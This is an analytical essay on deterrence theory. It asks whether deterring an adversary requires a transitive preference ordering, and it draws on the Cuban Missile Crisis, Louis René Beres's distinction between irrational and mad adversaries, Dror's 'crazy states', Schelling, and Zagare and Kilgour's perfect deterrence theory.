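# Irrational, Consistent and Mad Adversaries: Whether Deterrence Needs a Transitive Preference Ordering

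## Deterrence, preference orderings and what transitivity means

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than refraining. Governments rely on it against invasion, nuclear attack and terrorism. The usual theory assumes that decision-makers can rank their preferences and act on the ranking, which Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, counts as a core assumption of nuclear deterrence. Strategists disagree about which adversaries fail to meet this assumption. The political scientist Louis René Beres distinguishes an "irrational" adversary, which ranks some value above its own survival but may still rank its options consistently, from a "mad" one, which has no consistent ranking. On this view, threats can deter the first but not the second.

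Fidel Castro came close to being an adversary of the first kind in October 1962. The United States had found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and Castro expected an attack within 24 to 72 hours. On 26 October he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that an air strike on particular targets was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" (*Fidel Castro's Letter*, translation published by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library).

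Khrushchev took this for a proposal to strike first and rejected it. In his reply of 30 October, reprinted in the collection *Cuban Missile Crisis*, he told Castro that "the Cuban people would have perished heroically", and that communists struggle "not in order to die" but to win. Castro protested to the Soviet ambassador that he had meant a strike only after aggression against Cuba, according to Alekseev's (1962) *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*. The wording of Castro's original letter supports this. But he did not dispute that Cubans would have died. He wrote back on 31 October that they had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this had not led them to ask for the missiles to be withdrawn, according to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, a blog post that draws on a book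 about the crisis.

Many people would say that no threat could have deterred such a ruler. *Deterring Terrorism*, an article by Trager from the George W. Bush years, lists the usual reasons for doubting that deterrence works on terrorists. One is Robert Pape's claim that many of them accept their own death and are therefore "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else".

Castro's other statements make the last four words look too strong. Speaking in Havana in 1992 (*Castro Addresses Conference*), he said that he had never liked the missiles, because they would make Cuba look like a Soviet base and damage the revolution's image in Latin America. He said he had accepted them because he thought they would strengthen the socialist bloc, and that he would not have opposed their withdrawal on "acceptable and honorable" terms. Recollections from thirty years later are weak evidence of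 what he would have done at the time, but a letter of 28 October 1962, in which he agreed to hold fire on American aircraft while negotiations lasted, supports this account. He had things he wanted to keep, even if his country's survival was not the most important of them.

### Punishment and denial

A government can deter in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, as when a state promises to bomb an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a state fortifies its border heavily enough that an invader expects to gain nothing. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* points out that the two overlap. A minefield, for instance, stops an advance and kills the soldiers who attempt it.

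By either route, the deterring state is trying to change how the target compares acting with refraining, so the harm has to depend on what the target does. Someone who expects the same harm in any case has no reason to hold back, and Castro was close to that position. He thought an attack was almost imminent. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* quotes him telling the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara in 1992 that he had been certain an invasion would bring nuclear war, and that Cubans were resigned to the fate that "we would disappear". Another threat of destruction adds little to such expectations. An assurance that restraint will bring safety might change them a good deal, if the target believes it. President Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade, but Castro told the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, that he trusted Cuba's own determination more than Washington's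 word.

The target must also believe the threat. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, uses a two-move game to explain when it will. A Challenger either leaves the status quo alone or attacks, and if it attacks, a Defender either concedes or fights. The Challenger prefers a concession to the status quo, and the status quo to conflict. If the Challenger knows that the Defender would rather concede than fight, it attacks, because it expects no resistance. If it knows that the Defender would rather fight, it leaves the status quo alone, because attacking would lead to conflict.

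### Completeness and transitivity

The Challenger in this game needs to rank three outcomes. A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, defines it mathematically as a relation that is reflexive, complete and transitive. Reflexivity only means that every outcome is at least as good as itself, so completeness and transitivity are the substantive requirements.

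Suppose a ruler somewhat like Castro faces three possible outcomes: a negotiated settlement, a war that destroys both his country and his enemy's, and a foreign occupation. His preferences are complete if, for any two of these, he prefers one or is indifferent between them. Game Theory 101's *Are Terrorists Rational?* adds that there is no "decline to state" option. Completeness fails if he prefers a settlement to either of the others but cannot compare war with occupation. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent ruler would prefer occupation to war if the occupation were slightly milder, while a ruler who cannot compare the two may still be unable to.

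Transitivity requires that if the ruler prefers settlement to war, and war to occupation, he also prefers settlement to occupation. If he has the first two preferences but prefers occupation to settlement, his preferences form a cycle. He may still have a reason for each one. For example, he may prefer occupation to settlement because he finds signing away territory more shameful than losing it by force. But the cycle leaves him without a best outcome, since for each of the three there is another he prefers.

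Transitivity doesn't limit what a ruler can prefer. A ruler who ranks war first, occupation second and settlement last has a transitive ordering. Changing his mind doesn't violate transitivity either. Hudson Institute's *The Castro Interview* reports that Castro, looking back on his advice to Khrushchev, admitted that "it wasn't worth it all". He may have had one transitive ordering in 1962 and another decades later. Unstable preferences of this kind pose a different problem for deterrence from circular ones.

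### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Hammond traces to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. Suppose a trader prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, and will always pay a dollar to swap what he has for something he prefers. If he starts with *a*, he pays a dollar to exchange it for *c*, another to exchange *c* for *b*, and a third to exchange *b* for *a*. He is then back where he started but three dollars poorer, and his preferences would lead him to make the same trades again.

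Hammond does not think that this establishes much. If the amount the trader will pay dwindles towards zero, he may lose a little several times and never go bankrupt. The argument also leaves out the possibility that growing poorer changes what he will pay for each swap, and it covers only choices between pairs. It is harder still to apply to rulers, because one war or occupation usually ends the trading before anyone can lead them round the circle many times. The money pump identifies a disadvantage of cyclic preferences but does not show that people lack them, which psychologists have tested separately in choice experiments.

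Hammond prefers an argument from decision trees, which are diagrams of choices made in sequence. He holds that an agent's final outcome should depend on which outcomes are available, not on the order in which the choices arrive. The ruler with the cycle fails this test. If he is first offered settlement or war, and can then swap his choice for occupation, he picks settlement and then gives it up for occupation. If he starts with war or occupation and is offered settlement second, he ends with settlement. If he starts with occupation or settlement and is offered war second, he ends with war. An opponent who controls the order of the offers can therefore steer him to any of the three.

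Incomplete preferences cause similar trouble. In Hammond's example, an agent prefers *a* to *c* and *b* to *d* but cannot compare any other pair. It gives up *b* to pursue *a*, and then must choose between *a* and *d*. Because it cannot compare these, it may take *d*, which is worse than the *b* it gave up.

### From a ranking to expected utility

If there are finitely many outcomes, numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of them. For example, each outcome's score can be the number of outcomes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Completeness ensures that every pair can be compared, and transitivity ensures that a better outcome never scores lower, because it is at least as good as everything the worse one matches or beats. Numbers cannot represent a cycle in which settlement is preferred to war, war to occupation, and occupation to settlement, because settlement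 would need a higher number than itself.

These numbers show only the order of the outcomes, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1. The order is enough when the adversary is certain what will follow from each act, as in Quackenbush's game when the Challenger knows what the Defender will do. But most threats are uncertain, and an adversary who faces an uncertain threat is choosing between gambles. The ordering must then cover gambles as well as outcomes, and it must satisfy two more assumptions.

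Continuity is the assumption that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its chance is small enough. More exactly, if the ruler prefers settlement to war and war to occupation, there is some gamble between settlement and occupation that he finds as good as certain war. A ruler who gives one value lexical priority, so that every other value only breaks ties, violates continuity even though his ordering is transitive.

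Independence is the assumption that a preference between two gambles does not depend on the part they have in common. If the ruler prefers settlement to war, he must also prefer a coin toss between settlement and occupation to a coin toss between war and occupation, since both tosses include the same 50% chance of occupation.

An actor whose preferences over gambles meet all four assumptions behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with first deriving this result from axioms. These utilities measure the strength of preferences as well as their order. If settlement has a utility of 100 and occupation a utility of 0, and the ruler is indifferent between certain war and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of settlement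 and a 70 per cent chance of occupation, then war has a utility of 30.

### The condition for deterrence

With utilities in hand, the basic condition for deterrence fits on one line. The actor refrains when

U(refrain) > (1 − p) × U(act unpunished) + p × U(act punished),

where p is its own estimate of the probability that the other side will carry out the threat. The true probability matters only through that estimate. As long as the actor likes acting unpunished better than acting and suffering the punishment, the condition rearranges into a threshold for p:

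p > [U(act unpunished) − U(refrain)] / [U(act unpunished) − U(act punished)].

Some invented utilities give a sense of how the threshold moves.

| The ruler's situation | U(act unpunished) | U(refrain) | U(act punished) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads his country's destruction | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Minds it much less | 100 | 60 | 50 | 80% |
| Prefers it to giving up the act | 100 | 60 | 70 | No probability is enough |
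| Same preference, but the threat is to his cause | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Dreads destruction, but expects an attack even if he refrains | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same man. No threat against his country can deter him, because he would rather act and see it destroyed than refrain. A threat against what he cares about most deters him as well as a threat of destruction deters the ruler in the first row. The arithmetic does not show whether anyone can find such a threat and has the means to carry it out.

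Denial works by lowering U(act unpunished), which is an average over success and failure, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose success is worth 100 to this ruler and failure 30. If defences cut his chance of success to 40 per cent, acting is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 even without punishment, which is less than the 60 he gets from refraining, so he refrains. The defender does not need to know how he feels about his country's survival, but does rely on him disliking failure, since a ruler who thought a failed attack glorious would go ahead.

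The condition does not restrict what the actor values. A ruler can rank a faith, a revolution or a grudge above everything else, including national survival, and still satisfy it. But the condition does require the outcomes to have utilities. If a ruler's preferences over the outcomes are cyclic, no utilities can represent them, so the formula cannot predict whether he will refrain, though a threat may still influence him.

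The condition also doesn't restrict how the actor reaches its decision. Instrumental rationality means choosing what one believes will serve one's goals, whatever they are, while procedural rationality means reaching decisions by careful, well-informed and unbiased calculation. Quackenbush argues that deterrence models assume only instrumental rationality, so a leader who decides in a rage and on poor information still fits them if he picks the act he believes will bring the outcome he prefers.

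However, instrumental rationality does not obviously guarantee a transitive ordering. The concept of instrumental rationality goes back to David Hume, who held that reason serves desires and cannot create them. Sugden observes that on Hume's account desires cannot be consistent or inconsistent with one another, so anyone who calls cyclic preferences irrational has to show that they rest on inconsistent beliefs. He argues that the axioms of standard rational-choice theory are much stronger than Hume's conception can justify. If he is right, transitivity is an extra assumption about the adversary that needs separate evidence.

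## The view that irrational and mad adversaries are different

Beres, an emeritus professor of international law at Purdue University, builds his scheme on this extra assumption. If an enemy's preferences form no consistent ranking, a planner cannot tell what to threaten. Beres writes mainly for American and Israeli planners, mostly about North Korea and Iran.

### Three kinds of adversary

Beres (2017), in *Israeli Security and Enemy Rationality*, calls an adversary rational if it values its collective survival "more highly than any other preference or combination of preferences". He wrote the paper for the Begin-Sadat Center for Strategic Studies (BESA), an Israeli research institute, and applies the test to organised terrorist groups as well as states. The test is strict because it covers combinations of preferences. A state that would not risk destruction for conquest alone or religious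 merit alone still fails if it would risk destruction for both together.

An irrational adversary puts something else first. The examples in the 2017 paper are religious obligations and the safety of the leaders or their regime. *Complex Determinations* (Beres 2020), an online essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, adds the fulfilment of a "national destiny". Such an adversary may accept a serious risk of annihilation to get what it values most. But its hierarchy of preferences could be "fixed, determinable, and 'transitive'", and Beres concludes that threats could, in principle, deter it.

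All three adjectives matter to the argument, though Beres does not explain why. If the hierarchy is transitive, the adversary has a best option, and a threat that makes attacking less attractive can make restraint that option. If it is fixed, it will still hold when the adversary decides, perhaps years after the threat. If it is determinable, the deterring state can find out which threats would hurt. A planner could do little with a transitive ordering that changed every month or that nobody outside the enemy's cabinet could discover.

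A mad adversary has no calculable hierarchy of preferences, and Beres describes its actions as "necessarily random and unpredictable". He thinks a mad adversary would probably be worse to face than an irrational one, but he does not expect mad adversaries to be common. In 2017 he called it improbable, though not inconceivable, that some of Israel's main enemies would turn out to be mad. In 2020 he wrote that neither North Korea nor Iran appeared to be irrational or mad.

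The scheme is most useful when an act looks suicidal. In *Rationality, Irrationality and Israel's Changing Order of Battle*, Beres (2016) imagines a state that attacks Israel with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and fully expects Israel to destroy its cities in return. If the state's leaders believe that a religious duty to destroy Israel overrides everything else, the attack follows from their ranking, even though many observers would call the state mad. Willingness to die is therefore poor evidence that an enemy has no consistent preferences, because the other side may only have threatened something the enemy values less than its goal.

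A decision theorist might object that this state is rational, since it consistently pursues its highest goal. Beres would answer that he is using the word in a narrower sense. He writes in *Israel defense planning*, a column for the *Jerusalem Post*, "In matters of defense planning, rationality has a special meaning", by which he means that national survival comes first. The disagreement is partly verbal, and the claim that threats can deter the second kind of adversary but not the third does not depend on which sense is used.

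### A policy for each kind

Beres wants Israel to maintain a "three track" system of deterrence and defence, with one track for each kind of enemy.

Against a rational enemy, he relies on ordinary retaliation. The enemy must believe that Israel is able and willing to retaliate. He therefore favours putting nuclear weapons on submarines, where a first strike could not easily destroy them. He also favours gradually ending Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has such weapons, because an enemy may doubt a threat that Israel has only implied.

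Against an irrational enemy, Israel would have to threaten values other than national survival. Beres suggests in the 2016 article that the enemy's leaders may dread apostasy, shame or humiliation, and above all the charge that they defiled a sacred obligation. Or they may be willing to let much of their population die but fear their own violent deaths, in which case Israel could deter them by threatening them personally. He imagines leaders who make martyrs of their people while escaping with their own families to a safe haven.

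Beres himself points out that the second suggestion may fail because a leader who expects to become a martyr may not mind if Israel kills him. He does not discuss the difficulty with the first suggestion. It is hard to see how a foreign government could threaten a believer with apostasy, or why believers would accept an enemy's verdict on their faith. Beres has given reasons to think that a suitable threat may exist, but he has not shown that Israel could make it.

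This may be why he also wants missile defences against irrational enemies. The defences would protect Israel if deterrence failed, and they might deter by denial. A state willing to perish to destroy Israel has much less reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail.

Only pre-emption and missile defence remain against a mad enemy. Beres (2012) wrote in *The Jewish Press* that if Iran's leaders were genuinely mad, "all deterrence bets would be off the table". Yet he has little confidence in either option. He concedes that no missile defence is foolproof, and in 2016 he judged that a pre-emptive attack on Iran's nuclear sites would very likely do Israel more harm than good, because Iran had hardened, dispersed and multiplied them. Israel has since fought a twelve-day war with Iran, in June 2025, and joined the United States in further attacks in February 2026. In Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli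 Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Beres writes that the 2026 operations inflicted "substantial setbacks" on Iran, but this does not settle his earlier question of whether attacking would do Israel more harm than good.

Preparing to pre-empt can also make an attack more likely. In the 2020 essay, Beres describes how a sudden change in American policy might convince North Korea's leaders that the president was about to strike their nuclear forces. They might then strike first, whatever the retaliation. Much like Castro in 1962, they would expect an attack whatever they did, but to outsiders their strike would look irrational or mad. A government that prepared to pre-empt an enemy it thought mad could therefore provoke behaviour that seemed to confirm its belief.

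A state that mistakes an irrational enemy for a mad one would therefore give up on threats that might have worked, and might start a war instead. The opposite mistake is dangerous too, because the state would rely on threats that the enemy might ignore.

Beres has distinguished irrational adversaries from mad ones for well over a decade. Beres and Chain (2012) wrote in *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour* that an irrational leadership may have "a distinct rank-order of preferences". Beres repeated that irrationality is not madness in JURIST's *Facing Iran and Its Proxies in the 11th Hour* (2024). In JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026), he asks how Israel should maintain its deterrent after the two rounds of fighting, and considers whether a coalition of Sunni Arab states might replace Iran as its most formidable enemy. But in Manara Magazine's *Israel Iran and Nuclear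 War Part II* (2026), he still treats irrational states as a separate problem from the rational aggressor whom Israel must convince that retaliation would be unacceptable. His basic definitions seem unchanged since 2017.

His emphasis has shifted, however. In a BESA paper of August 2024, Beres (2024) argued that the risk of nuclear war could be at least as high among "sane" adversaries as among mad ones. That December, after the Syrian government fell, he warned in *Dialectics of a Different War* (Beres, 2024) that Iran had become more likely to feel "cornered" in a crisis and to act irrationally in extreme circumstances. This implies that a state can become irrational under pressure, in which case a planner cannot assign Iran permanently to one of the three tracks.

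### Dror's crazy states

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror (1928–2026) had already observed in his short book *Crazy States* (1971) that a state can pursue wild aims by sensible methods. The Algemeiner's *A ‘Crazy State’* (2011) reports that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had solicited the book. Critics at the time thought it brilliant but far from reality, and it won more respect after the Gulf War of 1991.

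"A crazy state can behave rationally in the instrumental sense", Dror wrote, in a passage that Middle East Forum's *Iran as a ‘Crazy State’* quotes. He meant that it can pick highly effective instruments for its crazy goals. This is possible because the word covers several separate things, as a detailed application of his concept makes clear. Jablonsky (1991), in *Strategic Rationality is Not Enough*, used it to study Nazi Germany for the US Army War College, and examined six features of such a state more or less independently:

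- **Goals.** Jablonsky concentrates on goals that involve external aggression, which can range from slight border incursions to a crusade to convert a region or the world.
- **Commitment.** Leaders may pursue these goals with more or less intensity and consistency.
- **Risk.** They may accept large risks for large gains, or look for gains at little risk.
- **The link of means to ends.** The methods they choose may or may not suit their goals.
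- **Style.** They may keep to diplomatic custom or break it, for example by seizing an embassy.
- **Capability.** A deranged Soviet Union would have mattered far more than a small country in the same condition, though weapons of mass destruction can make a small country dangerous too.

A state can be extreme in one of these respects and ordinary in another. Hitler's goals were extreme, but in September 1940 he put off the invasion of England because his naval staff reported that Germany had not won control of the air.

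These features also affect deterrence in different ways. An adversary's goals and commitment affect what it would give up rather than refrain from attacking, and so which punishments would be severe enough to deter it. Its attitude to risk affects how probable the punishment must seem. If it chooses means badly, it may attack even when attacking does not serve its goals. A deterring state may learn little about any of this from the adversary's style, since a government can break every diplomatic custom and still back down when the consequences would be too severe. Capability affects how much damage a failure of deterrence would do and whether the adversary can hope to succeed.

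Even whether an actor's means fit its ends can be hard to judge. Jablonsky, citing Dror, says that Julius Caesar's strategy was irrational to the extent that he based it on the entrails of chickens, because entrails do not show which plans will succeed. Jablonsky also records an objection from Charles Reynolds, a scholar of war, that Caesar was instrumentally rational as long as the entrails helped him connect his means with his ends. The answer depends on whether the means must actually suit the ends or the actor only has to believe that they do. Deterrence works through beliefs, so the standard based on belief is more useful for predicting what an adversary will do, although actual fit is better for judging whether it will get what it wants.

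Philosophers have disagreed about whether goals can be irrational. Jablonsky illustrates the dispute with two writers of the 1960s who both used Satan as their example. Abraham Kaplan argued that rationality includes judging which values are worth pursuing, and that Satan is therefore a fool, however clever his schemes. Felix Oppenheim replied that if Satan has a fine mind he is a rational actor, and that this is why he is dangerous. Jablonsky keeps the narrow, instrumental meaning of "rational" and judges goals separately on moral grounds. In this sense, a state can be rational in its methods and crazy in its aims.

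Judging aims separately brings in the observer's own standards. Jablonsky admits that calling a state crazy is partly a culturally biased value judgement based on Western norms. His example is Egypt's President Anwar Sadat, who in 1973 was willing to lose a war against Israel militarily to improve his political position. He lost militarily, and his position improved. The Israelis, most of whom saw no substitute for victory, had not anticipated an offensive that Egypt could not win. Dror used the term "convex mirror effect" for a similar error among Americans, in which they see another country as a small or distorted copy of their own.

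Dror and Beres use the word "crazy" in nearly opposite senses. Beres uses it for a mad adversary, one without a consistent ranking of preferences. Dror's crazy state may be deeply committed to its goals and pursue them with great skill, so most of the states he had in mind would be irrational in Beres's terms, including the one he feared most, a "crazy martyr state" that felt no taboo against a doomsday machine. JNS's *Stimulating Revolt in the Crazy State of Iran* applied the label "crazy state" to Iran after the war of June 2025. A reader who took "crazy" in Beres's sense would conclude that threats against Iran are pointless, but this does not follow from Dror's definition. Dror's counter-strategies ranged from occupation to capitulation, and included limiting the damage and encouraging revolt.

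### Where Beres's definitions slip

Beres sometimes blurs the distinction between irrationality and madness, on which his policy depends. His 2020 essay first describes madness as an "'idiosyncratic' or manifestly altered ordering of preferences", but the next sentence describes it as the total lack of any consistent ordering. A dictator might value the recovery of a sacred relic above his country, his family and his life. His ranking is idiosyncratic, but it may be perfectly transitive, and a credible threat to destroy the relic could stop him. Beres's policy would have Israel prepare to pre-empt him if he counts as mad, as he does under the first description, but threaten the relic if he counts as irrational, as he does under the second.

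The word "altered" could also mean that an adversary's preference ranking keeps changing, so a threat could deter it today and fail next month. Beres tells planners to assess how likely an opponent's preferences are to change, but he lists this separately from the opponent's rationality and gives it no track of its own.

The second description is the one that fits Beres's policy and the one he uses most often. But it has no category for the many possible adversaries between a fully transitive ordering and a total lack of consistency, such as one that ranks twenty outcomes sensibly and has a single cycle among three minor ones. A cycle also does not make behaviour random. The ruler whose preferences form a cycle among settlement, war and occupation may choose the same way every time between any two of them, and an opponent who knew his preferences could predict each choice. Prediction fails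 only when all three are open to him at once.

Elsewhere Beres describes what an outsider can see rather than what the adversary is like. He writes in the 2017 paper that the mad have no "calculable" hierarchy of preferences, and in the 2016 article that they have no "discernible" order. But a secretive government could have a firm ranking that nobody abroad can discern. Planners may be unable for a time to tell such a government from one with no ranking, though better intelligence might reveal what the secretive government values. If they treat the two alike, they may attack a state that a well-chosen threat could have deterred.

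Beres also draws the line between rational and irrational inconsistently. A footnote to his 2020 essay defines rationality as an ordering that always puts national self-preservation first, but he writes in the main text that "even rational national leaders" could sometimes rank other priorities above collective preservation. By the footnote's definition, leaders who did so would not be rational. He also describes a dictator, plainly Kim Jong Un, who values personal power and legitimacy above everything else and so will not give up his nuclear weapons. By Beres's own definition, Kim should be irrational, but a page later Beres says that North Korea does not appear to be irrational.

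He could defend this last judgement. Kim can hardly keep power if his country is destroyed, so in most situations a threat to the country also threatens what he values most. The two rankings would lead to different choices only if he could save himself by sacrificing the country, or save the country by giving up power. For everyday deterrence, it may not matter which ranking he has.

### Schelling's collection of attributes

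In another footnote to the same essay, Beres quotes a long passage from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. The passage is a problem for any division into three kinds. Schelling denied that decision-makers lie along a single scale from complete rationality to complete irrationality. He wrote that rationality is "a collection of attributes" and that people can depart from it in many different directions. Most of his examples are compatible with a consistent ranking that puts survival first.

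| Departure from rationality | Could the adversary still rank survival first, and consistently? | How a threat might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A disorderly, inconsistent value system | No | The punishment may not reliably count as worse than refraining |
| Faulty calculation | Yes | The adversary misjudges the chance or the cost of punishment |
| Inability to receive messages or to communicate efficiently | Yes | It never learns of the threat, or misunderstands it |
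| Random influences on decisions or on their transmission | Yes | An attack goes ahead although the leaders did not choose it |
| Collective decisions by people with different values | Each member could, but the group might not | The threat moves some members and not others |

Only the first of these is madness in Beres's sense, and none is irrationality in his sense, since none consists in valuing something above survival. Yet he gives almost the same list, in a footnote of his own, as the forms that "decisional irrationality" can take, and he attaches the footnote to a sentence about states that rank other outcomes above staying alive. The footnote therefore makes madness one form of irrationality, although he insists in the main text that they are different. It also counts miscalculation as irrational, so a state that puts survival first but calculates badly would be both rational and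 irrational. He later writes, however, that faulty calculations could mislead "a perfectly rational enemy state".

Beres's own writing supports a good reply. At the end of the 2017 paper he says that rationality means only the intention to maximise certain preferences or values, and implies nothing about whether the actor's information is correct. According to the 2016 article, too, a judgement about an enemy's rationality must rest on its prior intent. He can therefore argue that his three categories sort adversaries by what they want, while most of Schelling's departures from rationality concern how they reach and carry out decisions. An enemy in any category could miscalculate or miss a message. He would have to give up the footnote that calls these failures irrational, but he could keep all three categories.

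This reply implies that the categories settle less than the three-track policy requires. Knowing that an enemy consistently ranks survival first is not enough to show that retaliation will deter it. If its early-warning radar is unreliable, a stronger threat may even do harm, because its leaders will have more reason to fear a surprise attack and less time to check an alarm. A direct line between the two governments and better safeguards against accidental launch would help more, and neither measure belongs to any one of the three tracks.

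Beres now accepts much of this. In *Nuclear War in the Middle East*, a version of which BESA also published, he argues that the greater danger to Israel comes from sane and rational enemies who miscalculate, reason poorly or suffer a computer failure. He also lists accidental firing, unauthorised launch and coups as dangers. He even thinks that nuclear dangers spread among several Iranian decision-makers would threaten Israel more than a single mad or irrational leader. He supports these comparisons with argument alone and gives no figures, because he thinks a nuclear war would be a unique event whose likelihood nobody can express statistically.

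But the same article also treats madness and irrationality as one danger, in which it includes decision-makers driven by jihadist theology. Under the 2017 definitions, such people would usually be irrational rather than mad, so Israel would look for something they value that it could threaten.

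## The view that a consistent adversary is rational whatever it wants

Most game theorists would call such decision-makers rational if they rank their options consistently and choose accordingly. Frank Zagare, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, has defended this usage in the study of deterrence for more than three decades. In *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter, he writes that a player can have "totally unreasonable objectives" because it is badly misinformed about the world, and still be rational if it acts to achieve them. In *War is not a game, but we should play it like one* (2023), he writes that the goals can also be immoral. On this usage, Beres's "irrational" enemy is a rational actor with unusual preferences, and only his "mad" enemy is irrational.

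An actor that is rational in this sense may still do badly. In one of the textbook's examples, two rival states each decide whether to arm. Whatever the other does, each is better off arming, so both arm and end up in a costly arms race that both like less than mutual restraint. Two irrational states that did not arm would have done better.

People who argue about Iran often use "rational" more loosely. In *Do Some Men Want to Watch The World Burn?*, Elkus (2013) complained that American hawks called Iran's government irrational and therefore ready to destroy itself for its faith, while doves argued that it wanted to survive and so would not. He thought both sides misunderstood the term, which means only that an actor's preferences are "coherent enough to allow choices to be made". A government that wants to survive may still go to war because it is uncertain about its opponent or because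 the alternative looks worse. In Elkus's account, Japan gambled on war with the United States because it otherwise expected to give up its hopes of an Asian empire.

Zagare's models require each player to have a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, since in a game with four outcomes he scores them for each player from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. His verbal definition of rational players as "purposeful" is looser, because a ruler whose preferences form a cycle might still choose purposefully between any two outcomes. Defining rationality this way does not remove the gap that Sugden found between Hume's idea of rationality and the axioms of modern theory.

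### Rational actors who decide badly

Zagare defended the instrumental definition in his 1990 article "Rationality and Deterrence". Many critics of deterrence theory had argued that real leaders fall far short of careful, unbiased calculation. He replied that such failures of procedural rationality can be consistent with instrumental rationality, which is all that many deterrence models assume.

Suppose a president listens only to a flatterer, loses his temper, and orders an invasion because he believes the other side will not fight. A historian who discovers that he ignored three intelligence reports has shown that he decided badly. Her evidence would count against the model only if it also showed that he chose an act he expected to leave him worse off.

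Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, adds that anyone who weighs every course of action and picks the best is also instrumentally rational, but that an actor can be instrumentally rational after weighing hardly any. Quackenbush (2004), in *The Rationality of Rational Choice Theory*, extends the same defence to rational choice theory throughout political science.

The reply works well against evidence about how people reach decisions, but it makes prediction harder. If the president's false beliefs are compatible with the model, nobody can use the model to predict his actions without knowing those beliefs. The reply also does not address evidence about preferences themselves. Psychologists have found that people may reverse a choice when an experimenter describes the same options in different words, which casts doubt on the preference ordering as well as on how people reach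 decisions.

### The two-move game

Zagare and Marc Kilgour, a mathematician at Wilfrid Laurier University, built their theory of deterrence from a family of games. The simplest has two moves, and Quackenbush uses it to explain credibility. A Challenger makes a demand, and the Defender either concedes, so that the Challenger wins, or fights.

The Challenger prefers winning to the status quo, since otherwise nobody would need to deter it. The Defender may or may not prefer conflict to conceding, and the Challenger may or may not prefer the status quo to conflict.

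Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. At the last move, the Defender chooses conceding or conflict, whichever it prefers. The Challenger foresees this, so at the first move it is in effect choosing between the status quo and the outcome of the Defender's reply.

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat credible if the Defender would prefer to carry it out when the time came. He calls it capable if the Challenger would rather keep the status quo than act and suffer the threatened response. A threat can be both, only credible, only capable, or neither.

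| The Defender's threat | Its reply to a demand | The Challenger's choice at the first move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and capable | Fights | Prefers the status quo to conflict | Deterrence succeeds |
| Credible but not capable | Fights | Prefers conflict to the status quo | Conflict |
| Capable but not credible | Concedes | Prefers winning to the status quo | The Challenger wins |
| Neither | Concedes | Prefers winning to the status quo | The Challenger wins |

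In this game, a threat must be both credible and capable to deter. The second row matters most for Beres's irrational enemy. There, the Challenger fully believes the threat but acts anyway because it would rather have the war. Zagare uses this case against the strategic scholar Lawrence Freedman, who had called credibility the "magic ingredient" of deterrence.

### How goals change the threats that work

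The dictator who wants a sacred relic more than he wants his country or his life can be the Challenger. Suppose a neighbouring state holds the relic and threatens to bomb his cities if he invades. He expects to seize the relic even if his cities are bombed, and he prefers that outcome to the status quo, so the threat is not capable and he invades. An ordinary ruler who would like the relic but cares more about his cities would not invade.

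If the neighbour instead threatens to destroy the relic when the dictator's troops cross the border, the dictator compares a status quo in which he may still recover it with a war in which he loses it for ever. This threat is capable, and it will deter him if he believes it. Beres treats rational and irrational enemies separately, but a game theorist solves the game in the same two steps whichever ruler is in power and whichever threat the neighbour makes.

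Making the adversary believe the threat may be the harder part in this case. If the neighbour's people also revere the relic, they may prefer surrendering it to destroying it, and the threat will then be capable but not credible. The Defender may have little wish to carry out the threats that would hurt an unusual adversary most.

Capability in this sense depends on the target's preferences, not on the Defender's weapons. Zagare seems to forget this when he writes that the threat of nuclear retaliation "is clearly a capable threat". It is capable against most governments, but not against a ruler who would accept his country's destruction to get what he wants.

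Under this definition, a Defender can also sometimes make a threat capable without increasing the punishment, by making the status quo better for the Challenger. Zagare complains that earlier theorists tended to overlook the value of the status quo, partly because they concentrated on explaining why deterrence fails. If Elkus is right about Japan, its leaders went to war partly because they thought so little of what peace offered them.

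### Rational at every move

Earlier theorists of nuclear deterrence had also assumed that states were rational, but Zagare and Kilgour accuse them of applying that assumption inconsistently. The older theory, which Zagare and Kilgour call classical deterrence theory, held that nuclear war was the worst outcome for both sides and that mutual deterrence was therefore very stable. But in the two-move game, a Defender that ranks conflict last will concede, and a Challenger that knows this will make its demand, so deterrence fails.

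Zagare (2023) argues in *Double deterrence*, a paper for a project supporting US Strategic Command, that classical theorists avoided this result by treating the same state as rational when others deterred it and irrational when it deterred others. He quotes Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, who wrote that deterrence works only if the enemy expects "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us".

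In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) require players to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they may never reach. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement as the "perfectness" criterion, which gave perfect deterrence theory its name.

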